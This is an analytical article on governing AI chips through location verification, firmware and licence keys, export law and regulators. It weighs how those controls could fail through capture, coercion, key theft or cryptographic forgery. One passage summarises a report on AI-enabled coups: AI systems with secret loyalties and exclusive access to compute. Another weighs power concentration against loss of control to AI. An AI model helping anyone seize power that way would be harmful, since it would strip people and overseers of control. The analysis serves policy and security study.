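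The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the factory's record and tried to match the other two to it. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and 100% of the time (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%) when they used the better match from two runs. In a separate comparison on eight chips and 16 seeds, they confirmed that different seeds produce clearly different fingerprints.

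The paper acknowledges that picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of a million. It also does not show that a fingerprint survives shipping, changes in temperature or years of use. The scheme is secure only if nobody can simulate a chip well enough, or speed up the test enough, to answer from somewhere else.

Timing may be the hardest part of using a fingerprint to locate a chip. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, whereas the signal's journey takes milliseconds. A 1% variation in running time, or 29 milliseconds, would make the distance uncertain by about 4,350 km at the speed of light. Tee and Happel list consistent timing as a requirement but do not report how well their test meets it. The study shows that software can tell apart chips of the same model, which is useful for catching a swapped chip, but it does not yet show that a fingerprint can locate one.

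The scheme would also require someone to keep the server's list of unused seeds and their fingerprints secret. The chip contains no key, but a thief who obtained the list could prepare the right answers in advance.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest location scheme in operation is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in 2025 as an optional service for companies that run many of its chips. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way to find faults and save power. The customer installs a program on each server. The program reads measurements from the chips, such as power use, how busy they are and the health of their links, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer can watch the results there in near real time.

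Nvidia judges location from this data and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Its attestation service can also confirm the identity and firmware of some chips. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) lists three supported generations: Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Only the newer two have attestation within the service. Reports on Hopper chips therefore lack that cryptographic proof, even though an H100 can attest itself by other means.

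On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" from outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The requirement is meant to let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It does not cover US cloud companies with data centres abroad or foreign firms that buy chips for their own use.

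According to Nvidia, the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is fewer than CNAS's middle estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which models it covers or what will happen to a provider that declines. Nvidia also has not said whether BIS will receive any of the data outside an audit.

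Nvidia's location-tracking software only monitors chips. If it showed that a chip had been smuggled to China, Nvidia could not switch the chip off, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, but could probably use the data to work out how it got there. Location data also doesn't show who is renting a chip. A Chinese company can use a data centre in Malaysia over the internet without any chip leaving its permitted location, and US rules have covered that kind of access too since November 2026.

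The larger weakness is that the owner has to install the program and keep it running, and a smuggler has no reason to do either. Nvidia can still learn something from missing reports if it knows that it sold 5,000 chips to a provider and receives reports from only 4,000, but the other 1,000 could also be in broken servers, in storage or resold without the provider reporting it. The requirement will work best on providers that want to keep buying from Nvidia and will do little to stop a shell company that plans to take one large delivery and disappear.

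Jensen Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December left open how well Nvidia can police its customers. Mollman (2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*) reports that Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and pointed to Fleet Intelligence as a new way to detect smuggling.

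Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought Nvidia's chips. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 after visiting its data centres, where Huang said staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". He said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. Senators also asked about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang denied giving her any sensitive information, and China has denied the alleged links.

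The Megaspeed case shows the limits of visits, whatever investigators conclude about the company. Megaspeed was a large customer and Nvidia had access to the buildings, but Nvidia's chief executive still described the warning sign as an impression. Software that counted the chips from inside would have given Nvidia firmer evidence, if Megaspeed had agreed to run it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require the Secretary of Commerce to mandate location verification for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026. The verification mechanisms would have to use "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment" (quoted in Avellar and Grunewald).

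That phrase ties the duty to what chipmakers can do when the bill becomes law, so the duty doesn't depend on the secure enclosures and guarantee processors of the FlexHEG designs, which might take most of a decade to spread. The phrase doesn't specify a technique. Delay measurement would qualify, but the Commerce Department would have to decide what counts as feasible, and chipmakers would have strong reasons to dispute that.

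In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who once designed chips and is one of the bill's backers, told Reuters that he was preparing a bill under which regulators would track chips and stop those without a proper export licence from starting up. The duty to verify location would only help with tracking. As introduced that month, the Chip Security Act also required the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. Such a study could lead to an off-switch but would not create one.

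The industry can no longer easily claim that chips cannot report their location, because the market leader has software doing so on 100,000 of them. Critics have a stronger argument that the reports are unreliable in the situations that matter. The evidence is weakest for older chips, chips in transit and owners with the resources of a state. Honest cloud companies would pay to comply while capable smugglers looked for a way around the checks. Supporters can answer that most smuggling so far seems to have relied on shell companies and false labels, which a cheap technical check would make harder to use.

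Nvidia opposes kill switches, arguing that attackers could exploit them. That objection has much less force against a location check, in which a chip signs a random number and sends it back, because the check can't stop a training run. The location data is still sensitive, however. A complete record of where advanced chips are would show a rival or a thief which companies and governments have large clusters and where. An attacker who controlled the landmarks used to locate chips could also make lawful chips appear to have moved, prompting an investigation of an innocent owner.

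The bill has since become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and he gave it on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Five days later a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text, which is more than 4,000 pages long. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within the week. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) names the Chip Security Act as one of three chip measures in the defence bill.

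The other two bills would change who may buy chips and chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and a former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the legislation would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. A stricter ban makes smuggled chips more valuable, so the tracking rules would have more smuggling to detect. None of these bills had become law as of 8 December.

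### Who decides now

Several parties hold authority over AI chips in December 2026, and most of it still works through sales and contracts.

| System | Who decides | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot on Nvidia chips | Nvidia, by signing firmware | The chip rejects the firmware |
| Attestation on Nvidia chips | Nvidia sets the reference values, and whoever asks for the proof acts on the result | Nothing, unless somebody acts on it |
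| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia chooses who must enrol, and the owner runs the software | The chip keeps working, but the owner may lose future supplies |
| Intel On Demand | Intel, by signing the file for a feature | The extra feature stays off |
| US export licence | BIS | The sale becomes illegal, but the chip still works |

Nvidia appears in three of the five rows. It signs the firmware, defines what a healthy chip looks like, receives the location data and decides which customers have to supply it. Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, chipmakers would also set up the landmark servers, which would give them control of the timing measurements. Nvidia makes its money by selling to the customers it would be checking, so it may be slow to find that a good one is a smuggler. At the hearing, Scott asked whether companies could hold such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript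 of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia has so far responded by creating new posts, including a chief compliance officer who will report to both the chief executive and the board.

BIS can forbid a sale, demand an audit and seek penalties, but it depends on exporters for much of its information. The Chip Security Act would let it require better information without giving it keys to the chips.

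Owners keep more control over their chips than either party's rules suggest. They can leave Fleet Intelligence uninstalled or decline a firmware update, and their chips will keep working. That would change if makers shipped new chips with a licence check already in the firmware. Petrie estimated that a first version of the check would take months to write. Much of the rest is already in place: a signing key that every Nvidia data-centre chip trusts, a way for each chip to prove its identity, and a service that records where many of the chips are. An authority would need all three to refuse permission to chips in the wrong country, and Nvidia currently runs them all.

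## Which keys exist and how control of them can fail

Nvidia already has a firmware key, identity records and a location service. A licensing scheme would add a licence key and a licensing office. Anyone who controls one of these five could change whether a given chip runs, even if the chip checks only the firmware and licence signatures.

| Point of control | Who would hold it | What the holder could permit | What the holder could block |
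|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware key | The chip's maker or, in FlexHEG, several states together | Firmware that skips the licence check or trusts a different authority | Updates and repairs |
| Licence key | A regulator, a treaty body, a rival state or the maker | Any chip that trusts the key | Any such chip, once its licence runs out |
| Record of chip identities | The maker or an international body | A false device that passes for a genuine chip | A genuine chip, by leaving it off the record |
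| Location servers | Makers or states | A chip in a forbidden place | A chip in a permitted place |
| Licensing office | A regulator or treaty body | An owner or use that the rules forbid | An owner or use that the rules allow |

The proposals differ most over who should hold the licence key. CNAS (2024) suggested that the manufacturer or a regulator could issue licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives this role to a national regulator or a treaty body. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) mentions a regulator or a "counterparty", meaning the other side in an agreement. If the counterparty held the key, one state could enforce a rival's promise to stop training, but it could also shut down the rival's data centres in an unrelated quarrel.

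The licensing office would depend on others for the information it uses to make decisions. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect approvals to be automatic in normal times and to be refused when, for example, a chip has moved to a prohibited country. The office would learn of the move from the location servers and would need the record of identities to tell which chip had moved. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), the maker keeps that record, a list of every device's public key. If the list or a location reading is false, the office will make the wrong decision even if it is honest and guards its key well.

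Location servers can also have direct power over a chip. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that drop into a restricted mode unless a trusted location server, called a landmark, confirms that they are in an allowed place. Whoever runs the landmarks can decide which places are allowed, or shut down a particular chip by ignoring its requests. Anonymous requests would keep the operator from singling out a chip, but the operator could refuse all anonymous requests. If chips accepted confirmation from landmarks run by several states, it would be harder for any one state to disable a chip.

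Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe model locking, which uses a different kind of key. Chips would encrypt a model while training it, and an oversight body would hold the key needed to use the model elsewhere, so it could block the model's release without stopping the training. A mistaken release would be hard to undo because anyone who had decrypted the model could copy it, whereas a mistaken licence expires.

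### Why the firmware key can outrank the licence key

In Petrie's 2024 design, the maker signs the firmware that carries the regulator's public key. By signing a new version, the maker could transfer the regulator's role to another authority or remove the licence check. Either change would end the regulator's control of the chip, even if its private key remained secure.

Any of this can happen without the maker intending it. Petrie warns that somebody could steal the maker's key, or persuade an employee to add a backdoor or produce a modified version of the firmware. A release with an accidental flaw can also do lasting damage. Rollback protection makes a chip reject any firmware older than a minimum version stored in its secure memory, but the chip will still accept the flawed release until that minimum is raised above it. Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100 lists both rollback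 protection and key revocation, so Nvidia has some means of repair, but it still has to get the repair onto chips whose owners may not want it.

The firmware key is also more useful for permitting work than for blocking it, because owners choose which firmware to install. An owner who wants to escape licensing will install firmware without the licence check, but few owners would install firmware that stops their chips. The maker can impose a stricter check on chips already sold only if something else forces owners to update, such as a licence that requires a minimum firmware version.

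There may be more than one firmware key to guard. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that several manufacturers supply the components attached to each AI chip, and many of these components have their own firmware. If the FlexHEG guarantee processor were in the network card, the card's maker could hold a key as important as the chip designer's. To avoid leaving such a key with one company, Petrie and Aarne would have the processor accept only updates signed by enough of the agreed parties.

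Petrie's 2025 design fixes the public key for checking licences in the chip's circuit at the factory, so the maker cannot change it later. Petrie prefers this to writing the key in after manufacture, when somebody could enter the wrong one by accident or on purpose. Firmware could still stop the chip by failing to deliver licences to its blocks, but it could not make the blocks accept licences from another authority. The maker could still influence which key the chip uses when it sends the design to the factory. Petrie therefore recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

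Under the 2024 design, if a regulator lost its licence key, the maker could get the chips working again by signing firmware containing a new public key. The maker could replace a regulator that fell under bad influence in the same way. The 2025 design prevents both remedies because the key is fixed in the circuit. Choosing between the designs means deciding whether it is more dangerous for the maker to have an override or for no one to have one.

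### Wrongful signatures and wrongful refusals

A wrongful signature lets forbidden work run, and a wrongful refusal stops permitted work. Both are wrongful because they break the rules that the authority exists to apply. A signature that follows those rules can still turn out badly if the rules are bad.

The two harms last for different lengths of time. A licence of 10¹⁵ clock cycles runs for about a week, but a model finished in that week will still exist after the licence expires. A chip refused a licence can resume work as soon as one arrives, but by then its owner may have lost customers, and the customers may have lost a service they relied on.

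An owner whose chips have stopped because a licence was wrongly refused will complain at once, but an owner who got a licence through a mistake or bribery has good reason to keep quiet. An authority that judged itself by complaints would therefore hear about most of the licences it wrongly refused and few of those it wrongly signed, and would probably become too lenient.

Measures against unfair licence refusals often make dangerous training harder to stop, and vice versa. A stock of spare licences protects an owner from an unfair refusal, but it also lets a dangerous training run continue after a justified one. Petrie and colleagues consider letting authorities sign popular models as "safe", so that chips could always run them, even without a current licence. This would permanently protect users of those models, but a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release, when nobody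 could withdraw the approval. Petrie and colleagues therefore want careful decisions about who may grant such approvals.

A system that only verifies how chips are used avoids wrongful refusals, because the chips never need permission to run, but it also can't stop forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes discretionary controls, such as licences, as letting some party restrict particular devices "more or less arbitrarily". That power makes these controls useful in an emergency and dangerous if abused.

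### Six ways control can fail

Both harms can come from several kinds of failure, which need different remedies:

- Capture: a key holder's decisions come to serve an interest other than the one the authority was set up for, without force.
- Coercion: a key holder signs or refuses against its own judgement because of a legal order, a threat or economic pressure.
- Theft: somebody without the right to a key obtains it, or gains the use of it, without the holder's consent.
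- Collusion: people who are supposed to check one another agree to defeat the check.
- Loss: nobody can use the key any more.
- Forgery: somebody without the key produces signatures that chips accept, because the cryptography has failed.

Capture, coercion and collusion can lead to wrongful signatures or stop work. Theft and forgery of licences lead mainly to wrongful signatures, because a thief can issue extra licences but cannot stop the real authority from issuing its own. Losing the licence key can only stop work. These categories leave out honest mistakes, such as when Nvidia accidentally published a driver that lifted its cryptocurrency-mining limit.

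The line between capture and coercion needs the most care. If an official thinks a licence is unsafe but signs it because a court orders her to, this is coercion as defined here, even if the court is right and she is wrong. The term describes how she came to sign, while the rules determine whether the signature is wrongful. Whether this is coercion also depends on whose judgement is meant to count. If the law gives the final decision to her minister, who favours the licence, the authority has decided freely, although the official has acted against her own view.

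A company that signs firmware to keep a contract is harder to classify, because a contract renewal can be both a reward and a threat. If a chipmaker believes a release is unsafe but signs it because a large customer threatens to leave, the customer has coerced it through economic pressure. If the customer offers a new contract and the chipmaker starts to judge releases by what that customer wants, the customer has captured it. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the company would do if the pressure disappeared. A coerced company would return to its earlier judgement, while a captured one would keep judging releases by what the customer wants.

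Bribing an employee to sign altered firmware could count as capture, theft or collusion. It is capture if signing firmware is part of the employee's job, and theft if the employee has no right to use the key. It is collusion if two employees must approve each release and both take the money. The chip would accept the firmware in all three cases, but more secure key storage would prevent only the theft.

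Taking control of a key by force can be theft or coercion. Soldiers who seize a signing machine and operate it themselves have stolen the use of the key, but if they make the staff operate it, they have coerced the staff. Issuing a new key might fix the theft, provided the chips can be updated to accept it. It would not help staff who were still under threat, because they would hold the new key too.

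Someone who secretly edits an automated signer's list of approved owners also commits theft under this definition. The intruder can then use the key without ever seeing it.

### Petrie's threats and countermeasures

Petrie's paper on embedded off-switches includes a table of threats to the system that issues licences. The table covers key deletion, key theft and disruption of the network that carries licences.

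Deletion would be the most final failure, because an attacker who destroyed every copy of the licence key would permanently disable all the chips that depended on it. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several distant places, strict control over who can enter those places, and certified hardware security modules, which are hardened devices that store a key and do the signing inside, so the key never has to leave. However, each backup is another place to guard against theft.

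A thief with the licence key could issue unlimited valid licences. If the matching public key is built into the circuit, the authority could not make the chips reject licences signed with the stolen key. If the authority stopped signing licences, it would cut off its lawful users while the thief's chips kept running. Petrie again recommends hardware security modules and physical protection to guard against theft, and also recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key. Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does not unlock them all.

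How much batches help depends on their size. Petrie's main aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. If a million chips shared one key, a thief who stole it could use 100 times that number. With batches of 5,000, the same million chips would need 200 keys, and a thief would need at least two to reach 10,000 chips. Losing one key would also disable only 5,000 chips.

Those benefits disappear if all 200 keys are in the same vault. Petrie also does not discuss a manufacturing problem. The public key is part of the pattern that the factory prints onto the chip, so each new key would require changing at least one of the printing masks. Making 200 versions would probably cost too much, so a maker might settle for a few large batches. Even 200 batches would not help if one captured office decided on the licences for all of them.

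Chips stop if a network disruption keeps licences from reaching them, even when the key is intact. Petrie suggests issuing licences that last for days and, in an emergency, delivering them by satellite or on storage devices carried to the data centre.

The table covers intruders and broken connections. It omits capture and coercion because the paper leaves aside how an authority makes its decisions. Hardware security modules and locked rooms keep unauthorized people away from the key, but they don't stop an authorized official who has been bribed or threatened. Requiring several signers is the only one of Petrie's countermeasures that would also make it harder to misuse the key through one such official.

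### When the cryptography fails

Requiring several signers does not prevent forgery if they all use the same broken algorithm, because a forger who could imitate one signature could imitate the rest without approaching any of the signers. Al Ramiah and colleagues name licence forgery as a key risk of offline licensing and call for secure key management, which protects keys against theft but can't fix a flaw in the algorithm.

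The joint statement of 5 December 2026 made this risk less remote. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they had found were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods, but they warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Another laboratory could find the same weaknesses and keep them secret. The statement names no algorithms, so it is not evidence that anyone can forge the signatures on AI chips, but it gives designers a reason to ask how they would replace an algorithm that failed.

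Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. An off-switch embedded in a chip can't be updated that quickly because its algorithm and key are permanent. Replacing them means designing new chips and waiting years for the old ones to become uncompetitive.

Licensing in firmware is easier to change, but only if the change comes in time. The maker can send out firmware that checks licences with a new algorithm, and each chip will verify the maker's signature before accepting it. If that signature uses the broken algorithm, a forger could sign firmware too. Part of the signature check is often built into permanent hardware, the "root of trust" on which every later check depends. Stevens (2026), in *Post-quantum cryptography*, reports Dell executives' warning that the root of trust must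 be secure before attackers with quantum computers can forge firmware signatures. Securing it before attackers can exploit it also makes sense for weaknesses that need no quantum computer. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for FlexHEG updates from the start.

Petrie recommends a mix of security blocks for embedded off-switches, so breaking one algorithm would satisfy only some of them. The blocks without cryptography each store 10,000 secret bits, set at the factory, and the authority keeps a copy. When one of these blocks needs a licence, it picks about 50 positions at random, and the authority must reply with the bits at those positions. Each reply reveals part of the secret, so Petrie would use monthly licences for these blocks. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half of the bits.

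These blocks would still work if every known signature algorithm failed, but the authority would have more to protect. A chip that checks signatures needs only a public key, which is useless to a thief, whereas with these blocks the authority must store the same secrets as the chips. If a million chips each had 1,000 such blocks, the secrets would total 1.25 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. The factory that programs the blocks would also handle the secrets, so the authority would have to trust it not to keep a copy.

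## Capture: when lawful key holders serve other ends

A licensing office can fail even if nobody steals its key or threatens its staff. Suppose a government creates one to stop dangerous training runs. Ten years later, the office approves applications from the three largest developers within a day, takes eight months to decide on each newcomer's, and has never refused the defence ministry. Every signature is genuine and every chip works as designed, but the office now serves its biggest applicants and its own government.

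Critics of compute control expect something like this to happen. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Computing power is becoming essential to economic and military power.
2. Hardware licences would let a few people grant or deny it.
3. Authorities with such powers tend to be drawn to the interests of the firms they regulate, or of the government they belong to.
4. Licences would therefore help people who are already powerful to stay that way.

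Even if all of these arguments are right, they don't show that licences are a bad idea, because power might become just as concentrated without them. Much of the disagreement is about how concentrated power would become with and without licences.

### Compute as a source of power

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-China competition, predicts that AI will soon be powerful enough "to alter the balance of power among nations". Anthropic sells AI and was arguing for policies to keep America ahead, so it has an interest in the claim. But many critics of licensing share the forecast, which is why they worry about who would control the chips.

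*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could let a much smaller group seize power. A coup has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and either can refuse. If AI systems could do that work, the group would need less of their cooperation. The report's three main risk factors are AI systems built to be loyal to an institution's leaders, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. Compute licences bear most directly on the third, because anyone who could deny compute to everyone else would have exclusive access.

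The best reply is that any given task eventually stops requiring scarce compute. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, needed about a hundredth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests in *d/acc* (2025) that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. If so, no key holder could keep a particular capability from others for long, though a five-year lead could be decisive in a war or a coup.

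### How few people would decide

With an automated signer, one official could stop a company's chips by taking its name off a list. Officials can already use export controls to block the next shipment, but licensing would also let them stop every chip a buyer already had.

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, who advised the US government on chip export controls, warns that strict controls on AI chips would require monitoring what people do with them. Defenders of such controls often compare chips to uranium, but uranium in bulk has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track it without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and inspectors cannot identify dangerous uses without looking at what users are doing. The writer spent months searching for a technical way around this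 problem and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

Scott Alexander takes the opposite view in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He defends Plan A, a July 2026 proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to control AI chips jointly. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and submit to inspections, and either country would eventually be able to halt the chips' work at any time. Alexander compares this to US rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which are a nuisance to doctors and pharmacists but have not created a police state. He estimates that Plan A would move chip companies from about the middle of US industries by regulatory burden to about the 95th percentile.

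The medicine comparison works well for registration and inspection, but less well for the power to halt chips, because a drug regulator can close a pharmacy but cannot stop the pills people already have at home from working.

Alexander's claim that most people would never deal with the regulator is better supported. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. But a small market is also easier for a few people to control, and private companies already have some of that control. Udinmwen reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (November 2026) that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nvidia can enforce such a rule by refusing to sell to companies that break it. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues saw little sign that compute providers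 were using their position for political or ideological ends, but thought this might change.

### What studies of regulators have found

George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Each firm may have millions at stake in a rule that costs each member of the public a few dollars, so the firms hire experts and lobby while the public barely notices. Established firms especially want rules that keep out new rivals. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances. Trucks competed poorly over those distances, so the railways had less reason to object.

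Later studies offer better evidence, and their findings are more mixed. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, compared state and federal supervisors in the US, who take turns examining the same banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often. Since both groups examined the same banks, the difference must have come from the supervisors. State supervisors seem to have been more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. The researchers found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

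Such hopes seem to matter elsewhere. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found roughly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, where lawyers who later left for private law firms had been tougher on average, perhaps because winning hard cases showed off their skill.

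A compute-licensing office would have several features that make capture likely. It would deal with a few very large applicants, and its staff would need skills that those applicants pay well for. A national office would also be in much the same position as the state bank supervisors. If it refused a licence to the country's leading AI company, the country would bear the economic cost, while much of the benefit would go to people abroad.

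The office might also become too strict with newcomers, as Stigler's theory would predict. Suppose a licence application costs $5 million in lawyers, audits and security work. That adds 0.05% to the cost of a $10 billion training run and 10% to the cost of a $50 million one. A large developer could therefore gain an advantage over smaller rivals by lobbying for stricter paperwork in the name of safety. A captured office could sign too readily for large companies and refuse small ones too often.

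This evidence is all by analogy, because nobody has yet run an office that licenses AI chips. The studies support the claim that regulators often come to favour the interests around them, but they don't show that this is inevitable. The banking study suggests that it depends partly on whom the regulator answers to.

### The chipmaker's conflict of interest

A chipmaker that held the licence key would have a conflict of interest, because it would have to refuse its own customers. Petrie advises against that arrangement and sees a similar conflict in the design work. Makers want a mechanism that is cheap and minimally disruptive to their customers, so Petrie recommends that auditors and researchers with no ties to the makers review the design and try to break it.

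Petrie also suggests that makers might support licensing if it let them sell to customers that export controls now exclude. Their support would help get the mechanism built, but their stake in those sales would add to the conflict of interest. A maker that could sell to China only because its chips had an off-switch would have a strong reason to tell regulators that the switch was secure, and little reason to look hard for flaws.

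Chipmakers can be strict when leniency looks likely to hurt them. Nvidia's reported 51% rule and its decision to make some cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence both came in November 2026, while BIS and Congress were tightening the rules. Nvidia gave up some business in each case. But a company that becomes strict under government pressure may relax when that pressure eases, and it may also comply when the government wants something other than safety.

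### Military exemptions

Buterin writes that any safety regulation a government passes would by default exempt that government's military and the companies that work closely with it. He also thinks a military would most likely be responsible if a superintelligent AI caused a catastrophe. If he is right, ordinary licensing would exempt the most dangerous user.

An exemption would also make a coup easier, if Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right. A president who controlled both the licensing office and an exempt military AI project could use the office to slow every rival project, including those of other government departments, while the exempt project kept growing. The president would then have the exclusive access that the three researchers warn about, possibly without having broken any law.

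Buterin's remedy is to make industrial AI chips require weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would not be tied to a particular device, so the same set would work for every chip in the world. The bodies therefore could not keep an army's chips running while shutting off everyone else's. In an emergency, they could cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two.

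This would make favouritism almost impossible, because a captured signer would have no individual approvals to sell. But the signers could not stop one reckless laboratory without also stopping hospitals and universities that used the same kind of chip. They would probably refuse to sign only in an extreme emergency, so the scheme could not replace ordinary licensing. It also depends on every chip having the mechanism. A state that controlled a chip factory could order chips without it for its own forces. Buterin relies partly on random inspections to catch this, but inspectors would find a secret military site much harder to enter than a commercial data centre.

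### Whether power would be less concentrated without licences

Alexander thinks the default outcome is also a concentration of power. In the current race, some company could gain a commanding lead, and its government would then take it over, merge with it or lose control to it. Ordinary people would have little say in any of these cases. Plan A is supposed to spread power by capping how capable AI can become and sharing research so that more companies can reach the cap. Its designers predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

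But Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it. For example, it could ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without making companies publish their research. One critic objects in *AI 2040* that the plan has no actual procedures for making decisions. Without them, it is unclear who would set the cap on capability or settle disputes about it, the decisions that a captured authority would most want to control.

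Writers disagree about whether extreme concentration of power would be worse than losing control to AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a treaty, accepts that AI could produce extreme concentrations of power but says humanity could probably survive this, unlike a loss of control to AI itself. The essay by thedavidsj rejects that ranking, arguing that a permanent tyranny with vast suffering could be worse than extinction. It also warns against building such a system while democracies are weakening, since leaders could use it to lock in their own power.

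Neither side can reliably quantify the risk it worries about most. In his essay, thedavidsj accepts some controls, including certain export rules and customer identity checks, and objects mainly to severe ones. An authority that could only ask questions would be much less dangerous in the wrong hands than one that could stop every large cluster in the world.

### A foreign government with a key

To a chip owner abroad, an authority that loyally serves its own government is a threat. Suppose the United States created a licensing office, and a president used it to stop a foreign owner's chips in order to win a tariff dispute. That would be capture if the office had been created to stop dangerous training, but if its founding law told it to serve the national interest, it would be doing its job.

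Export licences show how easily the purpose of a control can widen. The US government justified its limits on chip sales to China on grounds of national security. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there in return for export licences. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. These arrangements gave the government a financial interest in approving sales that it had restricted as dangerous, though the sales may have been safe and the government may have had good strategic reasons to allow them.

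Remote shutdown reportedly exists one step earlier in the supply chain, in the machines that make chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable ASML's machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Its unnamed sources said that US officials had raised the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could shut the machines down remotely. The machines cost more than €200 million each and also rely on ASML for regular servicing and spare parts.

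TSMC's case shows that a buyer will sometimes accept a supplier's off-switch, but the circumstances were unusual. TSMC would presumably want the machines disabled in an invasion, and it had no other supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines. A Chinese company that bought an AI chip with a US off-switch would be the switch's likely target, and it could buy from Huawei instead.

A joint scheme would face a similar objection. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would probably reject a deal that let China catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as "technologically enforced containment". Giving both countries equal power to halt chips would not settle this disagreement. A country with twice as many chips as its rival might lose more in a mutual shutdown, but it would have the advantage whenever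 the chips were running.

### China's complaint and Nvidia's answer

China raised the sovereignty objection against a chip that, according to its maker, had no off-switch. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to fit within US export limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded an explanation and documents about "backdoor safety risks". It was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. About two weeks earlier, Nvidia had said that Washington would let it resume H20 sales.

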